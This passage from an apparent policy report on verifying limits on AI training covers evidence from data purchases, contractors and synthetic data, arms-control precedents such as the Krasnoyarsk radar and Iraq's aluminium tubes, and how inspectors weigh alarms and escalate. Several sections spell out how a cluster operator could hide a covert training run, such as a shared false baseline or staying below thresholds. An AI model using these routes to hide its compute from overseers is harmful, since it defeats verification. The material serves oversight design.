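An inspector could ask AI providers to report large suspected campaigns. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum use, and for subscriptions with the throughput of a large business. A lack of reports would not prove that an operator is innocent, though. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. If so, SenseTime's own requests need not appear in Anthropic's traffic, and the vendors' sales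 records would be better evidence.

Copied outputs supplement web text. If each of the 151 million exchanges had 2,000 tokens (a guess), they would come to 0.3 trillion tokens, or 2% of the example's training set. They matter because models can learn reasoning and programming from them that they learn poorly from ordinary web pages. A developer can do without them if it accepts slower progress. ByteDance reportedly did so in 2023, when it barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

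### Contractors and practice tasks

After a model has learned from text, developers improve it with human judgements, expert-written solutions and practice tasks. The people who supply these are outside the developer's organisation and have invoices for their work, so they are some of the most useful witnesses to data gathering. They see what a customer wants a model to learn, but they rarely know which model it is or how large it is.

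Code names may not hide the client very well. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, a large supplier of such work, had left thousands of pages of project documents open to anyone with the link, including confidential material about work for Google, Meta and xAI. An inspector interviewing contractors could ask for the instructions they received, which show more than the name on the contract.

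An inference company can say that its contractors check the quality of its current service, and many do. That work should relate to what users ask and to the faults of a model the company already serves. It would be odd for the company to buy thousands of new physics problems with worked solutions, because a finished model can't learn from them. A few hundred might be for testing the model, but an order of 100,000 is much more likely to be for training.

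A company might buy practice tasks for reinforcement learning to test its agents, but testing requires far fewer tasks than training. The builders of the tasks know roughly how many they delivered.

AI can replace some of the people who write training tasks and grade answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and that Zhipu had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests. Nvidia has released the grading model and environments that it used for Nemotron 3 Ultra. An operator that relies on these tools may have no contractors for an inspector to interview.

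### An operator that already has the data

All of this evidence is weaker against an organisation with a lawful AI business, which bought its books years ago, already employs contractors and runs a publicly known crawler. Its new models also mostly reuse old data. DeepSeek built V4's training set on top of V3's, and Nvidia adapted the mixtures from two earlier models. A hidden run could use the same files as a permitted one, so nobody would need to gather new data.

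In such a case, the inspector should record what data the operator has when the agreement begins and ask which declared model each later purchase is for, rather than look for the original collection. Under a ban on large training runs, spending on expert work and practice tasks should fall sharply. If a supplier's sales to the operator stay level, the operator needs to explain how it uses the material. Under a conditional limit, however, the operator can attribute all of these purchases to the permitted model, and the inspector can't tell from the data whether a second model was trained on the same files.

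### What synthetic data changes

Synthetic data is training material that a model writes. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia had an open model from Alibaba rewrite web pages from 110 Common Crawl releases, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. At the average speed of DeepSeek's service, about 1,850 output tokens per second for each chip, the example's 20,000 chips could write that much in less than a day:

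2.1 × 10^12 tokens ÷ (20,000 × 1,850 tokens per second) ≈ 57,000 seconds, or 16 hours

Alibaba's model is much smaller than DeepSeek's, so it would probably be faster still.

Synthetic data can also replace some expert work. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that a collection of legal datasets raised a smaller model's average score on a set of legal tests from 64.6 to 74.7. A model produced much of the material by summarising court decisions and regulations or turning them into questions, work that a developer might otherwise have paid lawyers to do. Some of the gain may only reflect practice, because some of the datasets use the same kinds of question as the tests.

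Synthetic data moves the evidence from outside suppliers into the cluster. Generating it is real inference, so like rollouts it fits a cover story of inference and would pass a check that the declared model produced the recorded tokens. But a synthetic-data job stores its outputs instead of sending them to users. If an inspector samples internal requests and finds that millions of web pages are being rewritten and stored, the operator should be able to name the model that will be trained on them.

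### Data that would still expose a project

The cover story that a cluster only runs inference is hardest to maintain when the operator has placed large new orders for expert solutions or practice tasks, or stores synthetic text with no declared use. Web text and code are weak evidence of training, since an AI company will have both anyway.

A scientific cover story is easier to contradict, because a centre that simulates weather or materials needs measurements and simulation inputs, and has no obvious use for ratings of chatbot answers, bulk novels or a rival model's reasoning. Even 60 TB of web text would be worth asking about, if an inspector could find it among the simulation files. There may be an innocent explanation, since some scientific centres train language models openly, as the Swiss did with Apertus.

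A project could avoid most outside suppliers by relying on public text, released environments and synthetic data. Its model might be weaker, but perhaps not by much. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports accuracy on a par with other leading open models, and anyone can reuse the training data that Nvidia released. Suspicious data gathering is therefore a good reason for an inspector to investigate, but its absence is almost no evidence that an operator isn't training a model covertly.

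## Deciding whether a mismatch is a violation

An inspector of a cluster with 100,000 chips will almost always find something that doesn't fit the declaration, such as a rack missing from the accounts or an alarm from a power monitor. Somebody then has to decide whether it indicates a violation. Governments have faced the same problem with other dual-use equipment. In two well-documented disputes, American analysts concluded that another country's stated purpose was a cover story, correctly in the case of a Soviet radar and wrongly in the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes.

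### A radar in the wrong place

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited the defences the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. As Reagan (1987) explained in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, each side could put early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. Radars for tracking objects in space could stand anywhere and face in any direction. Soviet officials said a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, was for space tracking.

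American analysts spotted the Abalakovo radar in July 1983 and compared it with radars whose purpose they already knew. According to the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), it stood about 760 km from the nearest border and faced eastern Siberia, where the Soviet early-warning network had a gap. Its antennas were tilted at 20 degrees, like those of other early-warning radars, whereas Soviet satellite-tracking radars combined antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees to cover the whole sky. The radar therefore fit the prohibited purpose, early warning, much better than its declared purpose of satellite tracking.

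Soviet records later confirmed this. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reports that the government approved the radar in 1979 as part of its early-warning network. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) describes an internal note from December 1986 in which a Communist Party official conceded the violation. Moscow offered to turn the station into a space research centre before it agreed to dismantle the disputed parts, and the foreign minister admitted the breach in 1989 (*Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*, Los Angeles Times).

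Twenty US senators went further than the evidence in 1988 when they wrote that the site strongly suggested a role in directing a missile defence. The Soviets apparently built the radar there to be near transport and to save money, according to a 1986 CIA report that Hoffman cites. Proof that a cluster trained a prohibited model would likewise not show what the operator wanted the model for.

### Tubes for rockets

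In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it for bombs. Iraq said they were for 81-millimetre rockets. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry into the intelligence failure, explains that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in a rocket Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had meant them for centrifuges.

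The analysts could have known about the match. The Department of Energy had published the Iraqi rocket's dimensions in August 2001, but the US Army's two main rocket analysts were unaware of them. When a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, the CIA refused because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* says leaked correspondence showed the CIA knew the tubes matched the Italian rocket, which would make its judgement even harder to excuse.

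Many analysts gave too much weight to whether the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. They could, but a centrifuge made from them would have had only a fifth to a quarter of the capacity of Iraq's earlier prototype, and Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to produce material for one bomb a year. An inspector would make the same mistake by treating a cluster's ability to train a model as evidence that it had done so.

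Analysts also counted Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets against it, calling the rockets a "cover story". The WMD Commission concluded that the analysts' theory "almost could not be disproved". Iraq would certainly have given this explanation if it was true and might have given it if it was false, so the explanation was at best weak evidence of innocence and could not be evidence of guilt.

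The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tested the explanation instead. Its inspectors visited rocket sites, interviewed staff, sampled tubes and began to review contracts, according to the agency's report as quoted in *Smoking Rockets*. They confirmed that the rocket programme existed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the agency's director told the UN Security Council in January and March 2003 that the tubes did not suit centrifuges, but the United States still invaded Iraq that March.

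Some facts never fitted the rocket explanation well. Iraq had asked for more precise tubes than its rockets had used before, yet it accepted lower-quality local tubes. The post-war investigators attributed this largely to bureaucracy and to engineers' fear of a demanding boss. An honest cluster operator's explanations may sound just as weak.

### What an alarm is worth

Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely if the operator is cheating than if the operator is honest. The radar's position and tilt were more likely if the operator was cheating, whereas the tubes fitted the innocent explanation better. If a check's error rates are known, an inspector can do the calculation explicitly. The inputs in the following example are invented.

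Suppose that 20 of 1,000 clusters are cheating, so the prior chance (the chance before any check) is 2%. A check raises an alarm at 90% of the cheating clusters and at 5% of the honest ones:

20 × 90% = 18 correct alarms

980 × 5% = 49 false alarms

18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27%

As with the detector for cryptocurrency miners, most alarms are false because cheats are rare. With a prior of 30%, the same alarm would put the chance of cheating at 89%, so two governments with different priors could reasonably disagree about what it means. The WMD Commission thought it reasonable for analysts to start out suspicious of Iraq, which had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, but faulted them for letting that suspicion harden into a presumption.

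If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first check's, it will also flag about 16 of the 18 cheats but only two or three of the 49 honest operators. An operator flagged by both checks then has an 87% chance of being a cheat.

But both checks might rely on the same baseline from the operator, such as its figure for how much work each chip does. An honest mistake in that figure could cause false alarms in both checks, and a deliberately false figure could hide cheating from both. Suppose honest mistakes cause 39 of the 49 false alarms, and false figures are why the first check missed two cheats. Each check on its own is as accurate as before, but the second now clears only about ten honest operators and catches neither cheat.

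| Result | Chance of cheating, independent checks | Chance of cheating, shared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm from the first check, second not yet done | 27% | 27% |
| Alarms from both | 87% | 32% |
| No alarm from either | 0.02% | 0.2% |

When two checks share a baseline, a second alarm adds very little evidence of cheating. Two clean results also leave the chance of cheating about ten times as high as they would if the checks used separate baselines. This matters more for cover stories, because a dishonest operator will choose its baseline with the checks in mind.

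The CIA similarly became more confident in its own view because the Army's rocket analysts wrongly said that the tubes were poor choices for rockets. The WMD Commission also found that a stream of daily briefings could look like confirmation even when every report came from the same source.

Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The layers collect different evidence, but inspectors would compare much of it with the same declaration, so one honest error in the declaration could cause several mismatches. Before treating a second alarm as confirmation of the first, an inspector should check whether a single mistake could explain both. For example, if the operator's figure for chip speed could be that mistake, the inspector should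 measure the speed on site and run both checks again. Alarms from chips that run the same software need similar caution, because one software fault could trigger several false alarms.

### From a question to a shutdown

A 27% chance of cheating is enough to justify asking questions, but not to accuse anyone. The next step should depend on how much it would burden an honest operator and what a dishonest one could do in the meantime.

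| Step | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | Cheap; settles most honest mistakes | Warns a cheat |
| Sample more records | Tests the explanation and reveals fairly little | Takes time; useless if the same person falsified all the records |
| Interview particular staff | They know the disputed fact at first hand | Their employer may punish them |
| Inspect without notice | Leaves little time to hide anything | Disrupts work and may expose trade secrets |
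| Halt the machines | Stops any run in progress there | Very costly if the operator is honest |

An explanation is most useful when it is specific enough to test, as Iraq's was. Asking for one can warn a cheat. To limit the damage, the inspector can first have the operator hand over hashes of its records, so that the operator can't alter the records unnoticed while preparing an answer. Baker and colleagues cite earlier arms-control research in favour of a permanent commission of experts, where such questions would be routine. The United States and the Soviet Union had one, but their dispute over Krasnoyarsk lasted for years despite exchanges there and elsewhere.

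If the answer is unsatisfactory, the inspector can check the suspect site much more thoroughly than would be practical everywhere, as the IAEA does when it recounts all the material at a nuclear facility. The expense of such a check gives operators a reason to keep accurate records. The inspector should interview everyone with the relevant job, because interviewing only one storage administrator would show the employer whom to blame.

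Trade secrets are a reason to increase access gradually. At first, a compliance test might output only "yes" or "no". Baker and colleagues suggest letting it reveal more if doubts remain. A few kilobytes could give away an algorithm, but a large model's weights would take far more. After that, people could read the declarations themselves, beginning with the operator's own staff. The inspector would read the code only as a last resort. An agreement could also make refusal to cooperate itself a violation, so an operator couldn't use secrecy to block the investigation indefinitely.

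A false accusation harms the accuser too. In the "Yellow Rain" affair of the 1980s, the Reagan administration alleged that the Soviet Union and its allies were using chemical and biological weapons, but it could not persuade America's friends. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that many of them concluded they couldn't trust America to keep the evidence straight. An inspectorate with that reputation would struggle to win support even when its accusations were correct.

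Halting the machines is an emergency measure. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping all 100,000 chips in the example would cost $4.8 million a day, plus the harm to customers. Stopping only the suspect 20,000 would cost just under $1 million a day. If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, the inspector usually has time to ask questions first, since two weeks is only a tenth of the 145-day run. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same chips would exceed the limit in 35 hours, probably before anyone had replied. The inspector should also have the operator save the contents of the chips' memory before cutting the power, because a sudden shutdown could destroy the best evidence.

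Baker and colleagues also mention the option of imposing a partial penalty, or a penalty with some probability, when the evidence is ambiguous. This would deter an operator from committing a series of violations that are each too ambiguous to punish. But if inspectors did this after a single alarm in the illustration, 49 of the 67 operators they penalised would be honest.

### When the evidence is good and nobody acts

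Decision-makers can also explain away sound evidence. A government that wants to save an agreement, or avoid a quarrel with a trading partner, might call 14 million missing chip-hours an accounting error. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. A year later, as Roberts recounts, he wrote that a cheat will plan how to escape punishment as well as detection.

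The Krasnoyarsk case shows how hard it can be to act even on strong evidence. In July 1988, five years after the discovery, President Reagan's advisers still disagreed about whether to declare a "material breach", which would have allowed the United States to suspend parts of the treaty. Powell, in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, told Reagan that some advisers thought declaring a breach was the only honest course. Others replied that no agency had proposed suspending anything, and that declaring a breach without acting on it would look weak. Powell's staff suggested that the Pentagon prepare a range of responses in enough detail to begin without further study.

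A radar takes years to build, so the United States could tolerate some delay. A 145-day training run would end long before a debate like that did. This is the main argument for agreeing on thresholds and responses in advance. For example, an agreement could require extra sampling if more than 2% of a cluster's chip-hours are unexplained in two consecutive reports, and an unannounced inspection if more than 5% are. If the operator refused the inspection, the suspect machines would have to stop. (These figures are also illustrative.) Nobody would have to make an accusation to start the process, and an honest operator would know what to expect.

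The rules should also state which findings would clear the operator, and the inspector should commit to those findings before hearing the operator's explanation. For Iraq's aluminum tubes, an obvious finding to include would have been a match to a rocket that Iraq had already declared.

Penalties have to do more than undo the violation. If a violator only has to stop the run and delete the model, it loses little by trying. For the same reason, Iklé expected punishment to deter better than restoring the earlier situation, though he warned that it would also burden the injured country. Under an AI agreement, the operator might lose some of its chips or its permits for other training.

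An operator can get around a fixed threshold by staying just below it. With 2% of the example cluster, or 2,000 chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about four years, but one of 10^24 would take only two weeks. A running total of unexplained chip-hours would help detect the longer run. A government can also refuse to apply a response it agreed to earlier, especially against a powerful state. In the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States had leverage because it could refuse to conclude a new strategic arms treaty, and it did so until the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar.
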